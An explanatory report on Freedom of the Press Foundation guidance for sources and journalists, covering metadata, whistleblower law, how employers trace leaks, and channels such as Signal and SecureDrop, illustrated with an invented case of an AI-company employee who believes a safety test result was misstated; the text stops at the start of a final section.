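# Freedom of the Press Foundation guidance for sources and digital security training for journalists

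## What the Foundation offers and how it tells a source to weigh the risk

The Freedom of the Press Foundation (FPF), founded in 2012, is a US nonprofit that defends press freedom. Much of its work is technical and helps journalists and their sources communicate without exposing themselves. According to its *2025 Impact Report*, FPF trained 3,369 journalists in digital security that year, and 67 newsrooms were taking tips through SecureDrop, its open source system for sending messages and files to a newsroom anonymously. FPF also develops Dangerzone, which turns possibly harmful documents into safe copies, and runs the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, a database of assaults, arrests, subpoenas and equipment seizures that journalists have faced. Its advocacy team files lawsuits and public records requests.

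The Freedom of the Press Foundation (FPF) publishes free guides for journalists, documentary filmmakers and sources. *Digital Security Education* describes the guides, training and tailored advice that FPF's digital security team offers journalists and filmmakers. For sources, meaning people who give information to a journalist whether or not the journalist knows who they are, FPF has a short guide on sharing sensitive leaks with the press. It opens with a warning that no software or advice is fully effective, and that going to the press may bring scrutiny or retaliation. The guide is for employees of any organisation, public or private. It contains no advice specific to AI companies, and no separate FPF guide for their staff was found.

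### Metadata, encryption and anonymity

The advice depends on distinguishing the content of a message from its metadata, which is information about the communication, such as who contacted whom and when. The Freedom of the Press Foundation warns that the US Postal Service photographs the outside of mail, so a sealed letter can keep its contents private but still leave a picture of everything on the envelope.

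File metadata is information inside a file about its origin, such as its author, date, device or location. AIWI, a support group for people inside AI companies, gives examples in *The AI insider's OpSec & Privacy Toolkit*. A photograph can carry the coordinates of where it was taken and the camera's serial number, and a document can carry its author's name.

End-to-end encryption lets only the people in a conversation read it, not the company carrying it. Anonymity means that nobody, possibly not even the journalist, can tell who the source is, and encryption alone does not provide it. If an employee sends a reporter an encrypted message from an account in their own name, outsiders cannot read it in transit, but the reporter knows who wrote it, a record may show that the two were in touch, and anyone who searches either phone may find the conversation. The information itself can also identify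 a source. If three people attended a meeting, an account of it narrows the possible sources to those three, however it was sent.

### The guide's questions, put to one case

The guide's questions are easier to follow with an invented case, in which an employee of a large AI company in California helps run safety tests. The company has told the public that its new model gave no meaningful help to testers who posed as amateurs trying to make a biological weapon. The employee has seen internal results in which the model did help, and believes the company misstated the outcome.

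FPF starts with the tip itself, which should have clear evidence behind it and concern something the broader public needs to know. A tip about a neighbour who doesn't pick up after her dog doesn't meet the second criterion, even with proof. Corruption among public officials is newsworthy, but reporters won't publish the claim unless they can verify it. The employee's tip does well on public need because people outside the company can't repeat the test and so depend on what the company tells them.

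Evidence is harder to provide because a published sentence and an internal table can disagree for innocent reasons. The table may describe an earlier version of the model, or a run that the team threw out because the grading was faulty. A reporter will ask about this, and the company will certainly raise it when the reporter calls for comment. Tech Worker Handbook's *Bring Your Story to the Media*, a guide for technology employees, explains that news publishers need proof because they are legally responsible for what they assert as fact, while platforms are mostly not responsible for what their users post. The internal table would be the best proof, but handing it over is risky. FPF says that sharing information may be less risky than sharing documents, because of file metadata, and asks sources to consider whether they need to send files at all.

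The Freedom of the Press Foundation also tells sources to consider the organisation's likely response, including who might investigate, what legal, financial and technical resources they could use, and how likely they are to do so. In its examples, a government agency that requires discretion from its staff may have enormous resources for a leak inquiry, while a local restaurant that restricts what its workers can say has few and may not want to investigate. A cook who tells the local paper about spoiled meat faces, at worst, an owner who asks around in the kitchen and perhaps calls a lawyer.

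The AI company is much closer to the agency. It has lawyers and security staff, and it probably keeps logs of what employees do on work devices, which FPF describes as common in well-resourced organisations. It may well use these resources to pursue a leak. In October 2026, OpenAI parted ways with three people who, it said, had violated its protocols for sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as two safety researchers and a programme manager who allegedly shared details with an outside AI testing group, rather than a newspaper. The three deny wrongdoing, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve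 AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) reported that Meta fired about 20 employees for sharing internal information with journalists. Leaks that nobody pursued don't make the news, so these cases can't show how often companies act on leaks, but they do show that large technology companies will investigate and dismiss people.

The guide also urges caution about information that only the source could know or material that only the source could open. Working at a large company does not protect a source if few people had the information. The AI company may employ thousands, but only ten of them may have seen the result of one test. The restaurant has perhaps six people in its kitchen, but all of them saw the meat, as did the supplier and some of the customers. An employee who was alone in raising a grievance also gives the organisation a strong hint when the same grievance appears in the press. If the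 employee in the invented case has already objected to the published statement in a meeting, no choice of channel will undo that. FPF leaves it to the source to decide whether the extra risk is worthwhile or whether the moral obligation is strong enough to accept it.

### What the law protects

FPF's guide mentions the law only to warn that a tip may violate a nondisclosure agreement or another contract. AI staff can have large sums at stake. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. The company backed down after press coverage, but they write that the law offered him little protection. The United States has no single whistleblower statute, and most existing protections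 depend on what a person reports and to whom.

The law closest to the invented case is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which bars developers of the most heavily trained AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One of those kinds is expert-level help with a biological weapon, so the employee's complaint fits. A false claim about how often the model gives bad medical advice probably would not. The ban also exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances, which is another reason to find out why the two results differ.

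Under SB 53, the employee may take the matter to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the report. These rights belong to "covered" employees, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who runs weapons tests very likely qualifies. Other staff rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations to government agencies and superiors.

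Neither law lists journalists among the recipients. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, supports this reading. According to the analysis, employees can now report a company's misleading safety statements, but only to the authorities, and SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent.

Federal trade secret law makes a similar distinction. Section 1833(b), in the U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions*, gives a person immunity from civil and criminal liability under trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney. The disclosure must be "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The immunity also covers sealed court filings, and it protects contractors as well as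 employees. It does not excuse unlawful access to the material or cover a call to a reporter. The lack of immunity doesn't by itself make the call a crime. A court would still have to find that a test result is a trade secret, and a claim for breach of a nondisclosure agreement is a separate matter. But the employee would have to argue these points without the immunity.

European law protects some disclosures to the public. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum rules that member states put into national law. It covers breaches of EU law in certain areas, such as product safety and consumer protection. A person may go public after reporting a breach to an authority, with or without an internal report first, if no appropriate action follows within the deadline, normally three months. They may also go public at once if they have reasonable grounds to believe that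 the breach is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or achieve little. Anyone who meets these conditions, and reasonably thinks the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach, is not liable for breaking a confidentiality clause or revealing a trade secret. No employment contract can waive this right. An employee in Paris with the same story as the one in California might therefore be able to go to the newspapers lawfully, if an authority had failed to act on their report or they could justify not reporting to one first.

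The main federal proposal in the United States, the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, or a failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger", to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or their own superiors. It would not change the position of the press. Its standard for danger is lower than California's threshold of 50 casualties. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. The bill went to the Senate's health, education and labor committee on 15 May 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a bill-tracking page, shows no later step. In June 2026 two of its sponsors offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had not adopted it as of 20 August, when Sayidali and colleagues wrote. A bill that followed on 9 October would protect people who disclose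 wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). The commission polices deceptive claims to consumers, so a misstated test result might fall within its authority.

To win a retaliation case, an employee has to show that they made a report, but to stay anonymous they must avoid anything that shows it. An internal complaint creates a legal claim but also links the employee's name to the grievance, which FPF warns about. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, but LawAI expects that companies could often work out who had used it, and notes that the law does not explicitly forbid them to try. The EU directive addresses part of the problem by protecting people who disclose anonymously even if their employer later identifies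 them.

Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does, so anyone who steals them has in effect stolen the model. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, and lets developers redact their safety publications to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The details of a biological weapons test could help someone build one. Insiders are sometimes a threat too. According to the Free Press Journal, the dismissals at OpenAI came after an engineer there was arrested for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

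None of these reasons excuses a false statement to the public, but they affect how much the employee should hand over. To show that the company misstated the result, a reporter needs the result and some proof that it is genuine. Sharing the test questions and the model's answers as well adds danger and does very little to help the reporter.

### A lawyer, Psst and AIWI

A lawyer is the safest person to tell first. The trade secret immunity covers a confidential disclosure to an attorney for the purpose of reporting a suspected violation. FPF advises sources to tell nobody unless they must, but it makes an exception for legal advice. A lawyer can judge whether the employee counts as "covered", what the nondisclosure agreement can still forbid, and whether the employee should report to the Attorney General before contacting a newspaper.

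Psst, a nonprofit for people in technology companies and government, centres its service on lawyers. An employee can leave an account or a document in its encrypted digital safe, and Psst looks for others with similar concerns at the same organisation. GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* reports that Psst received about 100 requests for support in its first year, including submissions from 55 employees to a test version of the safe. Most people wanted to talk to a lawyer straight away. Matching would help with the weakest point of the invented case, because two accounts of the same test make a stronger story and no longer point to one person. However, it works only if another of the ten people who saw the result has also gone to Psst. At the time of the article, co-founder Jennifer Gibson could confirm at least one match in total.

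FPF seems to have no guide specific to AI, and AIWI's toolkit comes closest to one. It takes insiders through a threat model, which covers what they need to protect, who might go after it, how, and what would make that harder. Much of this overlaps with FPF's questions about who would investigate and with what means. AIWI also offers help with secure hardware, and states that it does not ask or encourage anyone to act unlawfully.

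## How an employer can trace a disclosure through work devices and documents

The employee in the invented case has probably left a trail before contacting anyone, because well-resourced employers usually keep records of who opens which file. Martin Shelton describes these records in a Freedom of the Press Foundation advice column, replying to a journalist who had heard that the newsroom's IT staff could see what people typed. Shelton says they might be able to. Workplace monitoring has many layers, and an employee can check for only some of them.

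### What work systems record

Mobile device management (MDM) software gives an employer administrative control over a computer or phone. An administrator can use it to configure apps, collect usage data or wipe a stolen laptop. An employee can usually check for it in the system settings, under General > Device Management on a Mac or Accounts > Access Work or School on Windows.

An employer can also manage just the browser. When an employee signs in to Chrome with a work Google account, even on a home computer, the employer may be able to control extensions, see the last activity, and learn whether the employee typed a password into a phishing site. Chrome's built-in management page shows whether the browser is managed.

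An employer investigating a leak can use the audit logs in Google Workspace or Microsoft 365 to see who opened or changed a document and when. According to FPF's guide to Google Workspace, administrators can also search the contents of staff email and files, and set alerts for behaviour they consider suspicious. How much they can see depends on the edition the company pays for.

Administrators can also archive messages. Google says its Vault tool can retain, search and export email, files, meeting recordings and, when history is on, chat messages. Vault can even save drafts minute by minute, so an employee who starts an email to a newspaper from a work account and then deletes it may still have left the company a copy. FPF's guide to Microsoft 365 describes similar powers, with logs that cover virtually everything, even reading an email. Neither guide describes a setting that would show employees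 what the company keeps. FPF suggests asking the administrator about retention rules, and otherwise assuming that the administrator can see whatever employees can see in their own accounts.

The Microsoft guide also recounts a leak inquiry in which the company searched a blogger's personal email account. An ex-employee had shared unreleased software with the blogger, and Microsoft could search the account because it ran the email service. It later added outside lawyers to its review process for such searches. The case is a warning for staff at any AI developer that also runs an email service.

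FPF mentions keystroke loggers, screen-monitoring tools and network analysis only briefly and gives no way to detect them. It advises people to assume that an employer has some view of whatever they do in the office or on a work device. Network monitoring can also reach personal devices. An employer's virtual private network (VPN) routes a device's traffic through the employer's network, and according to Just Security's *What U.S. Federal Employees Should Know About Workplace Surveillance*, an administrator may then see what a personal laptop is doing, even at home. Joining the office Wi-Fi with a personal phone carries a similar risk. Web encryption normally hides which page a person visits from the network, but not which site. It gives little protection on a work device, because the employer may control the browser.

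A source who reads a news organisation's tip page at work may leave a record of the visit. In *You received a leak, now what?*, a 2026 training session that FPF presented with the hosting company FlokiNet, Pyrgiotis and Weber recommend that tip pages tell sources not to use company devices or networks. The tip page of The Intercept, a US news site, gives the same warning. It adds that Tor, which hides from the local network which sites someone visits, may not help because the only person using it in an office stands out.

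Shelton's column recommends reading the staff handbook and asking the IT team what it monitors, but it also warns that the employer may have a log of that. Such a log entry is harmless for a journalist who is curious about the newsroom's computers, but the employee at the AI company would have more trouble explaining why they asked about document logging a week before the story came out.

Much of this monitoring is reasonable. Employers need to install security patches, wipe stolen laptops, answer legal requests and investigate break-ins, and an AI company with model weights to protect has more to lose than most. Staff have also often agreed to it. In *Security*, a guide for technology workers, Mitchell points out that employment contracts often determine who owns phone logs, work emails and even the record of what someone printed, where and when.

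FPF advises people to keep personal matters on a personal phone and avoid using that phone for work. If an employer asks them to install something on it, FPF advises looking up what the software does and considering asking for a work phone instead. For a source's purposes, a personal phone with the employer's management software on it counts as a work device.

### From a log to a name

Investigators can use an audit log to list everyone who opened a leaked document, then compare that list with other records. Very few people may appear in both.

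Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI company has 4,000 employees. A newspaper reports the test result and quotes an internal memo about how to announce it. The logs show that 10 people opened the results and 40 opened the memo, but only four opened both. Browser records from work computers show that 12 employees visited the newspaper's tip page that month, including only one of those four. None of these records is suspicious alone, since the ten needed the results for their work and people read newspapers in the office, but together they narrow the search to one person.

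The employee who appears in both logs may not be the source. If those 12 visits were spread at random across the company, the chance that at least one of four innocent people had made one would be about 1.2%. That low figure makes the match look incriminating, but the calculation assumes that the source is among the four. The real source may have heard the figures in a meeting or read them on a colleague's screen, and so appear in neither log. The person who visited the tip page may have had a different grievance.

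In August 2019, The Intercept examined all seven indictments over alleged leaks of restricted government documents since Donald Trump became president. Some of the evidence came from workplace computers and the access logs of restricted databases. Investigators also used personal email, search histories, phone records and messages that the defendants had not deleted. Because the review covered only cases that led to charges, it can't show how often such investigations fail.

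### Reality Winner and the six people who printed

In May 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor at a US intelligence facility in Georgia, printed a top-secret report and mailed it to The Intercept. The outlet gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a copy while preparing its story. The Freedom of the Press Foundation writes in its article on metadata that a crease in the printed document helped the NSA identify her.

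In the FBI's account, the crease helped, but the logs played a much larger part. Garrick (2017) writes in *Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrant* that the folds suggested to the agency that someone had printed the pages and carried them out by hand. An internal audit then found that six people had printed the report. A check of their desk computers found email contact with the outlet only on Winner's. Garrick, an FBI agent, spoke to her at home on 3 June, two days after the agency had alerted the bureau, and she admitted printing and mailing the report.

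The email contact is weaker evidence than it sounds. BuzzFeed News' *A Federal Government Contractor Has Been Charged With Leaking To The Intercept* reported that, according to a search warrant affidavit, it consisted of a request for a podcast transcript and a confirmation. This exchange, apparently unconnected with the leak, distinguished Winner from five colleagues. It happened to point to the right person, but one of the other five might just as easily have sent a similar email.

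After a Budget leak to Radio New Zealand, an investigator interviewed more than 40 people, including those who had opened the report on a shared system, received it by email or printed it. The investigator asked what file format and version the reporter had seen, but the broadcaster declined to answer. The $20,000 inquiry did not find the source. Pyrgiotis and Weber use the case as an example of security that worked. Without a crease to suggest that the reporter had seen a printed copy, the investigator could not tell whether to focus on the people who had opened, received or printed the report.

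### The screenshots in the Perez-Lugones case

Aurelio Luis Perez-Lugones, a systems administrator for a US government contractor, allegedly took more care than Winner had. According to the FBI, on 28 October 2025 he opened a top-secret report, took screenshots of it, pasted them into a new Word document and printed the document. The printing record therefore showed only a generic title. The Freedom of the Press Foundation notes that the screenshots probably also left out some of the information stored in the original file.

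Investigators found the screenshots anyway, because his employer could retrieve copies of the printed pages as well as their titles. The Intercept could not establish which software the employer used, but its article *FBI's Washington Post Investigation Shows How Your Printer Can Snitch on You* (2026) reports that several commercial products let administrators view what staff have printed. One of them, PaperCut, has an optional archive that saves an image of every page, and staff may not know it exists.

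The printed copy also linked him to a particular article. He had cropped one screenshot so that one of the report's four bullet points was illegible. Three days later, The Washington Post quoted only the other three, according to Johnson's (2026) *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants*. Anyone working from the original could have read all four. Using screenshots may have kept the report's title out of the print log, but the cropping gave his copy a recognisable flaw.

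Neither the search affidavit nor the criminal complaint attached to it explains what first drew attention to Perez-Lugones. The FBI was following him by 12 December and had a camera on his home five days later. On 8 January 2026 agents stopped him, and he unlocked his phone. They found a chat with the Post reporter Hannah Natanson, whose home the FBI searched the following week. Messages in the chat were deleted after one day, but the latest were still there. In one, according to the Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention*, he said he would go quiet for a bit to see if anyone started asking questions. He probably wrote this within a day or so of his arrest, when the FBI had been watching him for almost four weeks.

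A grand jury indicted him on 22 January on five counts of transmitting national defence information and one of retaining it. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *DOD contractor charged with leaking classified documents to reporter* (2026) describes him as apparently the first person charged with leaking to the press under the second Trump administration. An indictment is not a finding of guilt, but prosecutors told a court that he had admitted mishandling classified information (CP24, *Possible leaker to Washington Post told officers he 'mishandled classified information'*, 2026).

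An AI company can't get a search warrant or put FBI agents outside someone's house, and it probably watches its staff less closely than a classified facility does. But any company can buy products that archive print jobs and keep audit logs.

### OpenAI's search from the published story

An employer can also start with the news article. In February 2026 The Information reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that OpenAI does this with a special version of ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI's security team gives the system the text of an article about the company's internal affairs. The system, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages, then identifies files and channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them.

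FPF advises that sharing information may be safer than sharing documents. That is sound advice for avoiding traces inside a file, but an employer can do this kind of search without a leaked file, by using the published facts to find the internal document and then listing the people who had access to it. Some people on that list may never have read the document. If the test result was posted in a channel with 500 members, the list narrows the search very little.

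It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, and no such case is publicly known. The company has fired people over alleged leaks, however it identified them. Woo and Palazzolo reported that it fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in 2024, and that it was not clear what the two had leaked. The dismissals of October 2026 allegedly involved disclosures to an outside testing group, so the company may have had no article to base a search on. Other AI companies do not seem to have described how they look for leaks.

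### Marks that travel with a document

If the employee hands over the results table, the file itself may contain evidence, and its metadata is the easiest kind to overlook. The Freedom of the Press Foundation recounts that in 2012 the magazine Vice published a photograph of John McAfee, who was on the run from murder charges, without removing its location metadata, and the authorities found him in Guatemala. Office files can also contain metadata inside metadata. Pyrgiotis and Weber give the examples of a photograph embedded in a document and the record of tracked changes.

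Some printers also add a pattern of tiny dots to the page that can identify the machine and the time of printing. Press coverage at the time suggested that such dots could have led the FBI to Winner, but Garrick's affidavit doesn't mention them.

An invisible watermark is a deliberate difference between copies. A company that wants to know which of ten people leaked a memo can send each of them a slightly different version. Using one of two spacings at each of four places in the text is enough, since this allows 16 combinations. Pyrgiotis and Weber warn about digital material that only one person can open, because a mark in it identifies that person.

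A document can also contain a canary token, which contacts a server when someone opens the file. Whoever planted the token then learns that the file was opened and from what internet address. According to Pyrgiotis and Weber, most well-designed viewers block this contact without asking, but Microsoft Office asks whether to enable macros (small programs inside the document) and Adobe Acrobat asks whether it may connect to a site. If the source or the reporter carelessly clicks yes, the document can contact the server.

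Writing style can identify a source too, as can the small flaws of a particular camera or microphone. Pyrgiotis and Weber point out that this kind of evidence is useful only with a second sample to compare. An outsider with an anonymous letter may not have one, but an employer with a shortlist of ten suspects has years of email from each of them.

### What the remedies remove

For photographs, FPF suggests taking a screenshot of the picture, manually deleting its location data, or sending it through the messaging app Signal, which removes the metadata. For longer documents, it recommends Dangerzone, which removes most file metadata. These methods work well against metadata, the problem in the McAfee case, but they don't reliably remove a watermark or printer dot that is visible in the image. Taking a screenshot on a work computer may also leave a record. Photographing the screen with a personal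 phone avoids the original file's metadata but creates new metadata, and the picture may show a reflection or part of the room.

In particularly sensitive cases, FPF wants news organisations to go further and recreate the file completely before they publish it or show it to anyone. That would have hidden the crease in Winner's copy from the NSA, giving the agency less reason to start with the people who had printed the report. It would not have helped Perez-Lugones, because a retyped document would still have lacked the fourth bullet point. Retyping also does not remove a watermark made by varying the wording between copies.

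Telling the reporter about the result without sending the file avoids any identifying marks in it. But the audit log on the company's servers still records who opened the original. In the invented case, ten people opened the results because their jobs required it, so the employee's entry looks like the other nine. Perez-Lugones, by contrast, allegedly searched for reports that his job gave him no reason to read. If the employee prints the table, takes a screenshot of it or opens it again shortly before the story appears, the log may gain an entry that none of the other nine has.

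## Choosing a way to contact a journalist

An employee who leaves nothing unusual in the company's logs still has to contact a reporter, and every channel leaves a record with somebody. The Freedom of the Press Foundation (FPF) advises newsrooms that someone with a tip about a large company known for its lawsuits needs to take particular care over how they make contact. FPF doesn't name one best channel, and Martin Shelton admits in its *Ask a security trainer* column of 30 November 2026 that he once wanted a simple answer too. The choice depends on the newsroom's budget and technical skills, the local law, and whom its sources need to hide from.

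### What each channel reveals

| Channel | Employer can learn | Carrier or provider can learn | Newsroom can learn | Difficulty | FPF's main warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary email or phone | Everything on a work account; contacts and times if it obtains the provider's records | Who, when and what | Address or number, often a name | Very easy | The provider can eavesdrop |
| Phone not linked to the source | Where the phone was, if it obtains location records | Number called, time, location and conversation | A number and a voice | Several careful steps | Pay cash; keep it away from the usual phone |
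| Postal mail | Clues on a printed page, if it sees a copy | The outside of the envelope and the area it came from | Whatever the source encloses | Easy | No return address; avoid familiar mailboxes |
| Web form | A visit to the news site, if made at work | Which site the source visited; a third-party host may read the tip | Whatever the source types | Easy | Safety depends on how the newsroom stores tips |
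| PGP-encrypted email | The same records as for email, without the content | Both addresses, the time and the subject line | Address and content | Hard | Use a separate email address |
| Signal | The app and chats, if it can examine the phone | Phone number, sign-up date, last connection | Username or number | Easy | No complete anonymity |
| SecureDrop | Tor use, if on its network | Tor use, but not the site | Whatever the source sends | Moderate | A lost codename ends the conversation |

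The Freedom of the Press Foundation (FPF) compares email to a postcard, because anyone who handles it on the way can read it. PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) encrypts the message but leaves the sender's and recipient's addresses and the subject line readable. The newsroom publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt a message to it, and keeps secret the key that decrypts it. Proton Mail encrypts messages between its own users automatically. If a source writes to a Proton address from Gmail, Google may still be able to read the message, and FPF says Proton itself holds some metadata, such as internet addresses.

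A source can call a journalist from a phone that isn't linked to their name, although this doesn't hide the call itself. The Freedom of the Press Foundation (FPF) advises sources to buy the phone and a prepaid card with cash, switch the phone on only in places they have no connection with, and keep it apart from their usual phone. Carriers record where phones are, so a phone switched on at home every evening points to that home even if it was bought with cash. A simpler option FPF suggests is asking to use the phone at a business the source doesn't normally visit.

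Postal mail doesn't require senders to identify themselves, and it can carry more data than the online channels. In the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Reddit asks, we answer*, SecureDrop engineer Kevin O'Gorman says mail makes sense for several gigabytes of files, which would be slow to send over Tor. But a reporter can't reply to an anonymous letter unless the source encloses contact details. This is a serious drawback for the employee in the invented case, because the reporter will probably first ask which version of the model the table describes.

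A web form protects a tip on its way to the newsroom, but the tip's safety after that depends on who runs the server. Harlo Holmes, FPF's head of digital security, warned in the same discussion that investigators can subpoena Google for what people enter in its forms.

### Signal

Signal encrypts messages and calls end to end, and it also encrypts contacts, groups and profile names. Its encryption is unlikely to expose a source. In November 2026 Google DeepMind published machine-checked proofs, written by AI agents, that the code for one-to-one chats keeps messages secret even from an attacker who controls Signal's servers. According to anoni.net's *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026), the proofs don't cover group chats. They also assume that the two people already have each other's keys, so a source can't use them to confirm that an account belongs to the newsroom.

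FPF's guide for sources lists three things that Signal retains: the user's phone number, the sign-up date and when they were last active. Pyrgiotis and Weber give a longer list that includes temporary keys and the internet addresses Signal uses to limit excessive traffic. They warn that if a government forced Signal to analyse live traffic, this data could help investigators map who talks to whom. Signal's sealed sender feature makes that harder by hiding the sender of a message from Signal.

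The subpoena that Signal (2026) published on 6 March shows what the company hands over in practice. A grand jury in Washington, DC, had asked for the creation date and last connection of accounts under 37 phone numbers. Seven of the numbers had no account. Signal had no relevant information for the requested period on another 24, and it supplied data on the remaining six. A second subpoena from the same court, which Signal published in November, named four numbers, only one of which had an account. Signal gave the time the account was created and the date, but not the hour, of its last connection.

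In both cases the investigators already had the phone numbers. From Signal's answers they could learn that a suspect used Signal, but not whom the suspect wrote to or what the messages contained. If the AI company's ten suspects all have Signal on their phones, such an answer does little to tell them apart. The company can't issue a grand jury subpoena anyway, although it could sue and try to get records through the court. Signal may have received requests beyond the published ones, because a court can forbid it to mention a subpoena, as one initially did with the subpoena for 37 numbers.

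FPF nevertheless warns that Signal doesn't provide complete anonymity. Registration requires a phone number. A source can set a username so that the newsroom never sees the number, but Signal still has it. Pyrgiotis and Weber suggest that investigators who find a source's display name on a reporter's device could ask Signal for the number behind it, though they know of no such request. Such a request might fail, since Signal's *Government Requests* lists profile names among the data the company cannot read. A username may be more useful to investigators, because Signal has to match it to an account.

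The phone itself is a bigger problem. O'Gorman points out that Signal needs its own app, which leaves more traces than using Tor Browser does. If the source saves the newsroom's number as a contact, the phone may also copy it to Google's or Apple's cloud. Disappearing messages are deleted from both phones after a set time, from seconds to weeks. But either person can still photograph the screen, and messages stay on the phones until their time runs out. Perez-Lugones had a one-day timer, and the FBI still found his latest messages.

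### SecureDrop

A source can use SecureDrop without giving a name, phone number or email address. They reach it with Tor Browser, a modified version of Firefox that sends traffic through a worldwide network of computers, so their connection to a website appears to come from somewhere else, probably another country. Each newsroom's SecureDrop has its own .onion address, which opens only through Tor.

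SecureDrop's *How to submit* tells the source to first set the browser's security level to Safest, which turns off JavaScript, the code that websites run in a visitor's browser. The site then shows the source a random codename. They should memorise it and destroy any written copy, because it is their only way back into the conversation and connects them to everything they have sent. They can then write a message or upload files, one at a time and up to 500MB each. When finished, they log out and restart the browser to clear the session. SecureDrop can't notify them of a reply, so they have to return and enter the codename to check for one.

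The newsroom's own server encrypts each submission as it arrives. Journalists download it and decrypt it in an environment without an internet connection, which protects the decryption key and contains any malicious software in the file. The older setup required two laptops and four USB keys. The newer SecureDrop Workstation needs one laptop running Qubes, an operating system that divides a computer into isolated compartments. Keeping the decryption environment offline therefore depends on software isolating the compartments. On 17 November 2026, the SecureDrop team patched a flaw that, according to SecureDrop (2026), could have let a compromised compartment attach any device. An attacker would have needed to already be running code on the system, and the team knew of no attacks.

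SecureDrop is also more demanding than Signal for both sources and newsrooms. A source who loses the codename can't receive any more replies, and the newsroom has no other way to find them. Pyrgiotis and Weber say that journalists realistically need a lot of time to deal with submissions. *Guide to SecureDrop*, an older study from Columbia University's journalism school, found that staff often considered checking the inbox tedious, though nearly all thought it worthwhile. FPF estimates the first-year cost at $3,000 to $5,000, and a newsroom also needs a secure place for the Linux servers and staff who can run them. These requirements probably help explain why only dozens of newsrooms use SecureDrop, although they include The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Guardian.

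For greater security, FPF's general guide suggests using Tor at a coffee shop the source doesn't normally visit, because a network's operator can see that someone is using Tor. The SecureDrop team's current instructions are stricter. They tell the source to connect to public Wi-Fi before downloading Tor Browser, and to use a computer they own, never a phone or tablet. They then direct the source to the full instructions at an .onion address. The version on the ordinary web is meant only to show newsrooms how the process works, and it warns that the reader's internet provider may already have a record of the visit.

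If someone followed the general guide at home, their internet provider could see that they had visited FPF's website, then Tor's, and then connected to Tor. The newer instructions avoid most of this trail, so they are the better ones to follow. The suggested wording for newsrooms in SecureDrop's *Landing Page* also rules out home networks. It warns that regularly checking the publication's website or social media can identify someone as a source, a risk that is easy to forget after sending a tip.

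The Freedom of the Press Foundation (FPF) has spent much of the past two years making SecureDrop easier for journalists to use. In July 2025 it began rewriting the program they use to read submissions, and it planned to release the new version, SecureDrop Inbox, in mid-April 2026. Version 1.8.0 came out on 3 December, according to SecureDrop. Journalists can now search the text of messages and resume large downloads that are interrupted. FPF's *The new SecureDrop Inbox is coming* lists Dangerzone and export to Signal as the next additions.

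SecureDrop doesn't yet use end-to-end encryption, because the server encrypts messages after they arrive. This is tolerable while the server is in the newsroom's own building, but a cloud company that hosted it could come under pressure to reveal what sources send. *The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) presents a replacement that encrypts messages between source and journalist, hides whose messages someone is fetching, and doesn't require sources to store anything on their computers. The paper includes mathematical proofs of the protocol's main security properties and tests showing that it runs at a practical speed in a browser. With the new protocol, newsrooms could rent a server instead of housing one. FPF planned to start integrating it in 2026, but sources were apparently still using the old design at the end of the year.

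### Anonymity and credibility

A source who gives no name is also harder to believe. FPF tells sources that it is often safer not to identify themselves, but that journalists want proof, which includes information about who the source is. The Intercept says on an older version of its source page that knowing a source's identity is always better for its reporting, and that it can often agree to keep the identity confidential.

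Newsrooms have reason to be wary when strangers offer them files. Pyrgiotis and Weber describe how people working for the Chinese state posed as whistleblowers to reporters at the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists. One offered a link to an archive of confidential records. The consortium concluded that the offer was probably an attempt to steal a reporter's login details.

When a reporter knows a source's name and has promised to keep it confidential, the source depends on the reporter's judgement, the security of the reporter's devices and the newsroom's willingness to fight a legal demand. FPF says reporters generally take that promise very seriously, but a newsroom can't lose or hand over the name of a source who stayed anonymous even to its reporters.

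It makes sense for sources to start anonymously when they can, because they can give their name later but can't take it back. SecureDrop suits this because it lets the source and reporter exchange messages. A source who correctly answers detailed questions about the company has shown some knowledge of it, even if the reporter still doesn't know who they are.

### The employee's choice, with and without the table

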